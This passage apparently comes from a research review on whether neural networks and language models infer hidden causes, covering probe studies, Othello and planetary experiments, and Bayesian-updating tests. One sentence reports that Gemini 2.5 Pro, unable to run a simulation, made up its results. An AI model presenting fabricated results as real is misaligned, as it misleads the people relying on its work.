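An architecture's failure at inference in a simple setting doesn't prove that it cannot succeed at inference in natural language. Agarwal and colleagues argue that it does, and so treat their tasks as a lower bound. But the LSTM that failed on their hidden-state task is a counterexample to using one simple task this way, since LSTMs tracked five hidden states at once when the rules stayed fixed. Success on a small process shows that an architecture and a training method can produce the right calculation for that kind of problem, but it doesn't imply success on text.

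Researchers can't calculate the exact posterior for text because nobody knows the process that generates it. Those who study large models have to use indirect checks, such as martingale tests, which look for inconsistencies among a model's own forecasts. They also have no agreed prior. In the small experiments, the researchers chose the distribution of tasks, so a departure from the posterior was clearly an error. If a language model's forecasts differ from a proposed posterior, the model may be wrong, or the researchers may have misdescribed the distribution it learned from.

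A language model also can't hold a full joint posterior in this form, because it has too few dimensions. A full belief about 20 yes–no questions needs $2^{20}-1$ dimensions, or about a million, while separate beliefs about each question need only 20. A language model has thousands of dimensions at each position and far more than 20 uncertain facts to represent. The networks trained on five processes suggest that it might represent facts as independent where it can, but the hidden causes in those experiments were in fact separate. In text, the author's nationality, profession and opinions are related, and the small experiments can't show which of these relationships a large model would keep.

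Training on a small process is also unusually thorough. Mess3 has 59,049 possible ten-token sequences, and the transformer in the 2024 experiment trained on at least 64 million samples, so each sequence appeared more than a thousand times on average. This gave training many chances to correct even small errors in the transformer's beliefs about the hidden state. By contrast, a language model's training data may include only a few documents in which a particular hidden fact matters.

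## Experiments on whether learned structure carries over to new tasks

In the experiments on small processes, the networks only had to predict the next token or estimate one quantity. Knowing a hidden cause should help with other tasks too. Someone who has worked out that coin A is being tossed can forecast the next toss, estimate the number of heads in the next hundred and decide whether to accept a bet on tails, all without watching more tosses. If a network has learned the hidden variables behind its data, it should need only a few examples to learn a new task that depends on them.

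### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a test called the inductive bias probe. The researchers start with a function $\phi$ that gives the true state for any input, such as the position on a game board after a list of moves. They give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network (continue its training) on this new task with a small set of labelled inputs. Then they record its predictions for other inputs. Despite the test's name, they do not read the network's activations. They repeat this 100 times, each time with new labels and a fresh copy of the network. Because the labels are random, the test measures which inputs the network treats alike.

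If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, the two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \,\big|\, \phi(x_i) = \phi(x_j)\big],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x_i) = \hat m_D(x_j) \,\big|\, \phi(x_i) \neq \phi(x_j)\big],$$

where the probabilities cover random pairs of inputs and random datasets. R-IB (the inductive bias towards respecting state) is high if inputs with the same state get the same prediction. D-IB (the inductive bias towards distinguishing state) is high if inputs with different states often get different predictions. A network that gave every input the same answer would have a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero, so both scores matter. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

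In the two-coin game, the state could be the counter's reading. The sequences heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads both leave it at 1. If fine-tuning teaches a network to label the first sequence 1, a network that relies on the counter will give the second the same label, but one that stores the whole sequence might not, even if a probe could read the counter from its activations. R-IB therefore resembles Kalburge and Lengyel's requirement that a representation discard irrelevant details of the input, but it measures this through what the network learns next.

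### Positions on a line and on a board

In the simplest test, a marker moves along a line of up to five positions. Each token moves it left or right or leaves it in place, and the state is its position. Another test uses Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs they trap. The input is the list of squares played so far, and the state is the resulting board.

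Vafa and colleagues trained five architectures to predict the next move. In both tests, the networks' top predictions were legal at least 99% of the time. The researchers then ran the inductive bias probe on these networks and on networks with random weights. Each table cell gives the score without training on moves, then the score with it. The line has five positions.

| Architecture | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
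|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On the line, training raised R-IB for every architecture, though scores fell as the line got longer. The transformer did worst, perhaps because it can't carry the position forward from step to step as the other networks do. On Othello, D-IB fell for every architecture. The transformer's R-IB didn't improve, so by this measure, training on 20 million games made it no better at treating two move orders the same way when they lead to the same board.

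This test may be too harsh for Othello. The inputs were all reorderings of a single ten-move opening, so many of the boards must have been similar. A player who understood the board perfectly might still guess that two nearly identical boards had the same label, which would lower D-IB.

The networks did better on less arbitrary tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to judge which colour had more discs, whether black had more discs in the top half or the bottom half, and whether black had more discs along the edges. Training on moves improved accuracy for every architecture on every task. On the first task, the transformer's accuracy rose from 75% to 96%. So something useful about the board carried over, although the transformer's inductive bias scores had not improved.

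Vafa and colleagues say that networks with better inductive bias scores did better on these tasks. They combine the scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report correlations of 0.46 to 0.97 with performance, but leave out the signs. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from the published scores of all ten networks gives similar sizes but negative signs (−0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), so networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. This is partly because the untrained recurrent network is among the least accurate but has by far the highest ratio, since its D-IB is almost 1. These results don't support using the ratio to predict how well a network will transfer.

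### Do networks merge states with the same legal moves?

The networks tend to confuse different Othello boards more when the boards have the same legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues found that the transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of such boards and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The other architectures showed the same pattern, both on Othello and on the line. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right next moves.

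Two boards with the same legal moves now may allow different moves later, so they need not be predictively equivalent. Next-move training may still lead a transformer to group boards by their legal moves, since it can process the whole game so far before each prediction. But boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, which could explain the grouping instead, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

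A network that groups states by their legal moves may still be able to tell those states apart. Vafa and other colleagues had earlier trained transformers to predict the turns in taxi rides through Manhattan. The networks found valid routes, but *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) concluded from their outputs that their underlying street maps were incoherent.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the 1.5-billion-parameter network trained on random routes. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations whether the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activations to move the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection next to its destination. In 200 tests, the network chose the right turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when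 the edit used random intersections. The network therefore had a good map and used it to choose turns.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the illegal turns to interference. The network represents about 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of mainly 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. On unusually long rides far from the destination, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions, so many of these mistakes still lead to legal turns. The network has a detailed map as well as this grouping by legal turns, and the grouping makes the map more robust.

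When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after each move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a harder test with forced detours, success rose only from 63% to 72%, so a weak position signal can't explain all the failures. Their defence also doesn't extend to a taxi network trained on shortest routes, in which they could reliably identify only 13% of intersections. The 2024 verdict seems too harsh for the network trained on random routes but about right for the one trained on shortest routes.

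### Planets and the law of gravity

For their best-known result, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

The transformer's predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. This is less demanding than it sounds, because planets often move little between observations. Forecasting that each planet stays where it is would give an $R^2$ of about 0.998, measured against each orbit's average position. But one step ahead, the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this simple forecast's, and after 100 steps it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

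In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small tasks whose answers were linear functions of this state. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

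where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. With the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

In a larger test on simulated systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They applied it to the transformer's force predictions for five samples of solar systems and got five different false laws. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance and never varies by more than a factor of two. They got Newton's law in all five samples when they instead used predictions from a simple nearest-neighbour method that received the true state.

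One objection is that the training data may not reveal the force. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's mass, but the force is proportional to it. Vafa and colleagues largely dealt with this by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. A single force at a known distance determines the product of the masses, which leaves only the dependence on distance to learn. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where the motion of both bodies carries information about the masses. Symbolic regression then gave $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which is still wrong, although it correctly decreases with distance.

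Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the predictions for all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. More likely, no short formula describes that function well, so the search finds a different poor fit each time. This is still evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse.

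The researchers also ran a version of the test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions in five solar systems and ten force values per system, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other points were poor. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, so a network that fails this kind of test may still have the relevant knowledge and only have failed to recognise that it applied.

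### Ellipses and forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. Every token starts with a random vector, so the network has to learn from the data that bins 3,500 and 3,501 are next to each other. In the trained network, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points.

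In smaller experiments on waves in one dimension, Liu and colleagues found that the quality of this map depends on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

With eight times as many bins, a network needs about 11 times as much data to learn an equally good map. A poor map would make it hard for a network to calculate distances, and therefore forces. But this can't be the full explanation, because the transformer predicted positions very precisely and so must have had detailed information about them in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network could store the map nonlinearly.

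They then gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped errors from building up over long forecasts. With suitable noise, these networks predicted better than networks that used tokens. What they encoded depended on how many past positions they received. With only two, a linear probe recovered the force almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.999) but the parameters of the planet's elliptical orbit less well (about 0.9). With 100, the probe recovered the orbit's parameters almost perfectly (about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9).

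Liu and colleagues call the network with two visible positions Newtonian. They call the network with 100 visible positions Keplerian, after Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses, and describe it as a curve-fitter that lacks true scientific understanding.

That criticism of the Keplerian network seems misplaced if the question is whether networks infer latent variables. The simulation that produced the data drew the size, shape and orientation of each ellipse at random, so these are the latent variables, and the network encoded all three. The force is not a latent variable, because it follows from the planet's position by a rule that is the same for every trajectory.

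Using the whole trajectory also makes statistical sense when measurements are noisy. With exact measurements, two nearby positions are enough to estimate the velocity and predict the orbit. But if each coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best level in one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, two positions give a poor estimate. The positions are 0.2 time units apart, so the error in each component of the velocity is about $0.1\sqrt{2}/0.2 \approx 0.7$, while a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has a speed of only 1 in these units. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out much of this noise, and the networks that saw more positions did make more accurate forecasts.

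The trajectories also don't determine which description is true. A program that moves planets around ellipses at the right speeds produces the same data as one that calculates forces, just as the single trick coin produces the same data as the two-coin game. Vafa and colleagues produced their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Newton's law is the better theory because it also covers cases where simple ellipses fail, such as three bodies of similar mass. The main training data in both studies contained no such cases, so a network would need an inductive bias to learn Newton's law rather than ellipses. Limiting the network to two positions is one way to provide it.

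### Reading a variable and using it

Liu and colleagues used probes, which can show that a quantity is present in a network but not whether it guides learning on a new task. Their results therefore don't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. The Newtonian network might still need many examples to learn to output forces, or might fail on orbits unlike those in its training data.

A successful probe may not show that a network learned anything. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain that a linear probe can also recover almost any smooth function of the input from a wide enough network with random weights. In their simulation with two hidden variables, a linear probe worked as well on an untrained network about 100 units wide as on a trained one.

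This could affect the comparison between the Newtonian and Keplerian networks. A network given two positions receives only four numbers, and even a random mixture of these may make the force easy to read out. A network given 100 positions mixes 200 numbers, which could make the force harder to read out even if both networks had learned the same thing. Probing untrained networks with both context lengths would test this. Beckmann and colleagues ran a similar control on the taxi network. A linear readout predicted the latitude of intersections with an $R^2$ of 0.99 from the trained network and 0.53 from an untrained one.

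Kutluozen and colleagues also suggest reversing the probe by predicting the activations from the hidden variables. In simulated networks with 1,024 units, the ordinary probe recovered the variables almost perfectly in every case. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.99 for a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, 0.78 for one trained without it and about 0.2 for an untrained one. Six pretrained image models scored between these extremes. The reverse test can therefore separate networks that an ordinary probe can't distinguish, but a network will also score lower if it encodes other useful information or encodes the variables along a curve.

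A network can have an internal map that a probe can read, use it for familiar questions and still fail to use it when learning a new task. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The network saw only codes for the cities, never their coordinates, but it developed an internal map of the world from which a linear probe could read the coordinates.

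Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them, along with some of the original data and a few examples of the other kinds. If the network had used its map to learn, it could have placed the new cities from one kind of question and then answered the others. Fine-tuning on questions about angles largely produced this result, but after fine-tuning on distances, the network could answer only distance questions about the new cities.

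Distances from three known cities are generally enough to fix a location, so the training data were sufficient to place the new cities. The network could also represent them, since a probe located them as accurately as any others when Park included them from the start of training. But when fine-tuning included distance questions, the probe's errors were nearly ten times as large as after fine-tuning on other questions. Gradient training seems to have stored the new cities outside the shared map.

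Park's result complicates the evidence from both probes and transfer tests. A network may not build on the structure that a probe finds in it. A failure to transfer does not prove that the structure is missing, because gradient training may have failed to use it. Vafa and colleagues' test measures the representation and the training method together, so it is a good test of how a network will behave when someone adapts it, but a less certain test of what the network already represents.

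### Many local rules instead of one

Instead of relying on the true state, a network may use many narrow rules that together usually give the right answer. In 2024, a group including Karvonen and Rager analyzed a network trained on Othello and found what they called a "bag of heuristics". Kumar, Clune and colleagues give an example of one of its rules in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). If a player has just moved to square A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. A person would use one rule about trapped discs for the whole board. The network's use of narrow rules is related to shortcut learning, in which a network relies on features that happen to work in its training data.

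Narrow rules and an internal board can exist in the same network. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out that researchers have found both in Othello networks, and conclude that a world model may explain only part of a network's behaviour. A network could also use a large enough set of local rules to calculate the board. If the rules gave the correct board in every position, the network would have inferred the state, though clumsily. The rules matter more when they fail in unusual positions, or when the network has to relearn each one for a new task.

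Kumar and colleagues propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if a network stores the same concept several times in separate places, and entangled if concepts that should be independent affect each other. They expect ordinary gradient training to produce such representations, and warn that these could harm generalisation, creativity and later learning.

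Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a former website where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network drew each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. Visitors picked the pictures they liked, and the site made mutated copies of the networks that drew them. Over many generations, one line of pictures led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same architecture as the skull's, gave it random weights and trained it by SGD until it drew the same skull.

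In the bred network, many units respond almost symmetrically to the left and right sides of the picture. Changing one weight can alter the skull in an orderly way, such as by opening its mouth. In the network trained by SGD, the two halves match only at the output, and changing a weight usually distorts the picture.

Two networks can therefore give the same output for every possible input and still have very different internal structures. But the experiment is a weak test of whether networks infer latent structure. The SGD network was trained on every pixel of a single picture, so it could draw each half of the skull separately, without learning that skulls are symmetric, and lose no accuracy. The bred network inherited a symmetry that appeared in its ancestors long before the skull did. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might produce a more unified representation.

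Kumar and colleagues also point to language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they reply that a network can give correct answers and still be fractured inside, as the SGD skull is. They are right, but this means that good behaviour can't count against the hypothesis. Researchers have to test it by looking inside networks or training them further.

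Later experiments suggest that fracture depends on a network's design and training. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that gradient training could produce more regular units in sparse networks, but only at certain depths that varied from picture to picture. They changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. No weight passed this test in networks produced by three standard methods for removing connections. When they instead removed units that duplicated others, some weights passed for all three pictures they tested.

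In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective instead. They added a second network to compress the activations of the first, and trained the first to be both accurate and easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular units. Two members of the team had also worked on the original hypothesis.

They also tested the method on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic with remainders. Transformers often memorise the training examples for this task long before they can solve new ones. With the second network, a transformer reached 99% accuracy on new problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps, though each step also involved training the second network. This is better evidence than the skull that regular representations help networks generalise. However, the new problems belonged to the same task,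 so the experiment doesn't show whether the more regular representation would also help a network learn a different task.

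## Evidence from large language models

Nobody can compute the ideal forecast for ordinary text, so researchers test large language models on problems with known answers. Some studies put the evidence in the prompt, so the model has to use it without changing its weights. Others spread the evidence across thousands of training documents and later ask the model about the hidden cause behind them. Results from 2024 often no longer hold for current models, which have changed quickly.

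### Do a model's forecasts agree with each other?

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found a way to test for Bayesian inference without knowing a model's prior. Take the two-coin game after heads, heads, tails, when the ideal forecast of heads is 0.68. Suppose the observer does not see the next toss but imagines it, using that forecast. An imagined head (probability 0.68) raises the forecast to 0.765, and an imagined tail (probability 0.32) lowers it to 0.50. On average the forecast is

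$$0.68 \times 0.765 + 0.32 \times 0.50 = 0.68.$$

The average forecast over the possible results of an imagined toss equals the original forecast, because an imagined toss is not evidence. A sequence of forecasts with this property is called a martingale. A forecaster who went up to 0.80 after an imagined head would average 0.70, and so would become more confident of heads without seeing any new data.

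The martingale property matters in practice if someone uses a model to fill in missing data. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the model's forecasts lack this property, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether it simulates that patient first or last.

Falck and colleagues asked models from Llama 2 to GPT-4 to continue a list of 50 random zeros and ones. Over 25 further values, most models stayed within the range expected from Bayesian inference, although GPT-4 fell outside it in two of the three settings. Over 100 values, models fell outside the range more often. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

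Long continuations are a harsh test of whether a model follows Bayes' rule. A model that follows it at 99% of steps has a 22% chance of departing from it at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) accepts that transformers violate the martingale property but argues that they still use information about as well as possible.

Passing the test would not have shown much either, because a crude rule that forecasts the share of heads so far also passes. After two heads in three tosses, the rule forecasts 2/3, and its average forecast after one more imagined toss is still $\frac23 \times \frac34 + \frac13 \times \frac24 = \frac23$. But in the two-coin game, its forecasts can be far from the ideal ones.

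People ask models questions more often than they ask them to continue lists of numbers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting five independently generated answers in the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift. If the forecasts form a martingale, their average must stay level, but a level average does not prove that they form one. The probabilities may also settle at values different from those they started with.

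### How much of the evidence counts

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) studied open models with up to about 12 billion parameters. Before seeing any flips, all of the models favoured heads. Being told the coin's bias had little effect on models without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), which mostly kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Example flips worked better. Three in the prompt improved the forecasts considerably, but even a hundred did not make them fully accurate.

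Gupta and colleagues tested how the models updated by showing them 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 flips of one that landed heads 25% of the time. They compared the forecasts with a Bayesian rule that multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by $\gamma$ with each new flip. With $\gamma = 1$, every flip counts equally. The best-fitting $\gamma$ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, depending on the model.

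The models discount old evidence substantially, although Gupta and colleagues describe them as Bayesian updaters with poor priors and a slight discount. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the total weight of the flips can never exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. For Llama 3.1 8B, $\gamma = 0.88$, so the forecast rests on the equivalent of about eight flips however many the prompt contains. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, the equivalent is fewer than two. Discounting this much might be sensible for someone who expects coins to be swapped, as they were in this experiment, but it is wrong for a coin that stays the same. The martingale test would not detect this error, because a forecaster who discounts old flips still doesn't change their forecast on average after an imagined flip.

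### Teaching a model to update

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the latent variable is a simulated traveller's tastes. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to the traveller, then learns which one the traveller wanted. The traveller has one of five strengths of preference for each of four features, such as price and number of stops. Excluding the one with no preferences, there are 624 possible travellers, which is few enough for an exact Bayesian calculation.

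The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations on new sets of flights. Choosing at random would give 33%.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| People (tested on 48 travellers) | 39 | 47 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the travellers' true choices | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on a Bayesian's guesses | 57 | 76 |
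| Exact Bayesian calculation | 58 | 81 |

Without further training, the small models learned almost nothing from the traveller's choices. Prompting them to think step by step did not help, and neither did giving them 30 rounds instead of five. Fine-tuning helped a great deal, and training them to copy the Bayesian's guesses worked better than training them to copy the right answers, even though the Bayesian's guesses were often wrong. What the models learned also carried over to recommending hotels and choosing real products in a web shop.

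Training on the Bayesian's guesses worked better than training on the right answers, even though some of the guesses were wrong. In the early rounds, the evidence does not determine the right answer, so a model trained on right answers has to learn from labels that are partly noise. The Bayesian's guess depends only on information the model can also see. With unlimited data, the noise would average out and the two kinds of training should lead to similar forecasts. With ten conversations per traveller, the network did not learn from the right answers the method that it could learn by imitating the Bayesian.

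*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines these models' recommendations and internal representations. The Gemma model trained on the Bayesian's guesses made the same recommendation as the exact calculation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on true choices. Linear probes could decode a belief about the traveller's tastes from the middle layers of both models, but more accurately from the one trained on the Bayesian's guesses.

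The researchers then replaced part of the activations with the typical pattern for a traveller with a particular taste, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when Bayes' rule required it to. The model trained on guesses scored 0.77 on this test. The other scored 0.52, close to chance, so the beliefs a probe could find in it seemed to have little influence on its recommendations. When the researchers fed the decoded beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight, agreement with the Bayesian rose by only 2 percentage points for the model trained on guesses but by 9 points for the other.

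This is good evidence for inference in representations, with two limits. The edit had to cover 33 tokens and eight layers to have an effect, so no single place in the network holds the belief. The developers also put the belief in the network themselves, by training it to copy a program that performs the inference.

### What longer reasoning changed

Newer models can write out pages of working before they answer. Developers call this reasoning, and it has overturned many of the older results. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein, each with its own distribution of hidden attributes. In the prompt, they gave a model all the probabilities, a prior and the results of up to six experiments, and asked for the posterior over the classes.

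When the models had to answer at once, even those released in 2026 gave the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points below the ideal. With reasoning, their posteriors were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as an ideal agent that also chose its own experiments. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. In a harder version of the task, the posterior has no exact formula and has to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this unprompted, but it could not run a simulation and made up the results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal.

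These models applied Bayes' rule by writing down the formula and filling in the numbers. This counts as inference in outputs, but it gives little support to the idea that a network infers hidden causes whenever it predicts the next token, because the same models failed when they had to answer immediately. The prompt also supplied all the rules, so the models only had to work out the variable.

Another test by Filbry and colleagues suggests that a model does not carry one stored set of beliefs from conversation to conversation. If someone gives a 60% chance to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, a bookmaker can sell them a bet on each for a total of $1.10 and pay back $1 whatever happens. When the researchers asked models about related events in separate conversations, they could construct sure losses of this kind more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule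 of probability. When they asked in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

*Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required models to find the rule as well. The models saw a list of cases, each with up to five yes–no features and an outcome. They then had to give the probability of the outcome for a new case and make a decision that depended on it. With at most one feature, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were perfect when allowed to reason. With three or five features, they made errors, mainly in the probabilities.

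Some of those errors may not be failures of inference. The chance of the outcome depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt did not say so. Five features give 32 possible combinations, and the list had 300 cases, so a model that used only exact matches for the new case would often have just five or ten. When Sun and colleagues scored the answers against the frequencies for exact matches, the losses from wrong probabilities shrank. The models had apparently used a different kind of rule, which the data did not exclude.

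Models that gave good probabilities also did not always make good decisions. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often chose an action that its stated probability did not support. Training models to report accurate probabilities did not reliably improve their decisions, and training them to decide well did not improve the probabilities they reported. A model can therefore learn to act correctly in a task like this without forming a belief that it can report or use elsewhere.

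Longer reasoning helps most when there is something to calculate. On open questions, such as forecasts of world events, it can make a model more confident in its initial answer. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures this by checking whether a model's belief before reasoning predicts how reasoning changes it. A Bayesian's initial belief can't predict the change, because anyone who expects to become more confident should already be more confident.

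### Hidden facts in the training data

None of these experiments shows what happens when the evidence is in the training data. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that even if a trained model forecasts like a Bayesian, gradient training may not be Bayesian updating over the weights.

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can infer a latent variable that no single training document reveals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distances between known cities and five hidden cities, which had names like "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but this was not in the documents. The training data included about 5,000 statements for each hidden city, all giving distances of at least 2,000 km with some noise added.

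On new distances of the same kind, the model's average error was 283 km. It also often correctly answered questions unlike any in the fine-tuning data, such as which country City 50337 is in or what people eat there. It did so without written reasoning and with none of the distances in the prompt. It was worse at distances under 2,000 km, including the distance from City 50337 to Paris, which should have been zero.

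Four other tasks had different hidden structure:

- In one, each document showed flips of a named coin, and the model later had to state the coin's bias. Even a statistician needs many flips for this, because an estimate from 100 flips has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.
- In another, the model saw pairs of numbers $x$ and $f(x)$ and had to write down the function $f$. It could do this for some of 19 functions, and could also invert them, but it failed to learn others.
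- In a variant, two functions produced the outputs at random, and nothing in the data indicated that there were two.
- The last task gave the parity of sums of named variables, each 0 or 1, and asked for the value of one variable. This is the parity problem that defeats gradient training on long strings, with the variables equal to 1 as the secret set, but the paper's example has only three variables.

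The models did better than the baselines on all five tasks. The baseline was usually how often a model gave the same answer when asked about a different coin, city or function. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. But Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex structures. These results are still the most direct evidence that training a large model can amount to statistical inference about a hidden cause.

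The researchers also put up to 200 of the documents in a prompt and asked the same questions. GPT-3.5 did worse this way than after fine-tuning, and it essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. The fine-tuned models therefore probably learned the answers during training, rather than recalling their training examples and working out the answers when asked. The comparison is not quite even, though, because fine-tuning used many more examples and the researchers did not let the model reason about those in the prompt.

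### Facts that work in only one direction

Language models often fail at a simpler kind of inference, which is reversing a fact they have learned. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the reversal curse in 2023, after fine-tuning models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. The problem also affected facts about real people. The 2023 version of GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

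If models inferred the fact behind the sentence during training, they would answer both questions equally well. They do make this inference when the sentence is in the prompt, so they can make it but do not apply it to what they learned in training.

A model can infer from thousands of distances that City 50337 is Paris, yet fail to infer the reverse of a sentence it was trained on, probably because training rewards only the first inference. Treating City 50337 as another name for Paris lets the model use what it has already learned about Paris to predict every distance in the dataset, which lowers the loss. Linking *Abyssal Melodies* back to its composer doesn't lower the loss if the model only ever has to predict the title from the name.

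In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues described this as a failure of latent learning, a term from psychology. A rat that explores a maze with no food in it still learns the layout, and uses it later when food appears. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks tend not to learn things that are useless for the current task but would be useful for a later one, both with reversed facts and in maze navigation. Performance improved when a retrieval system put the relevant training examples back into the model's input. The training data contained the information, but the weights did not store it in a form that suited the new question.

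Reward can't be the whole explanation. Park's small transformer also learned new cities from their distances and had a map where it could have placed them, yet it stored them separately. GPT-3.5 started with far more information about each city and had been trained on many more kinds of question, which may have made the shared representation easier to learn through gradient training, though neither experiment tested this.

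### Inferring a character

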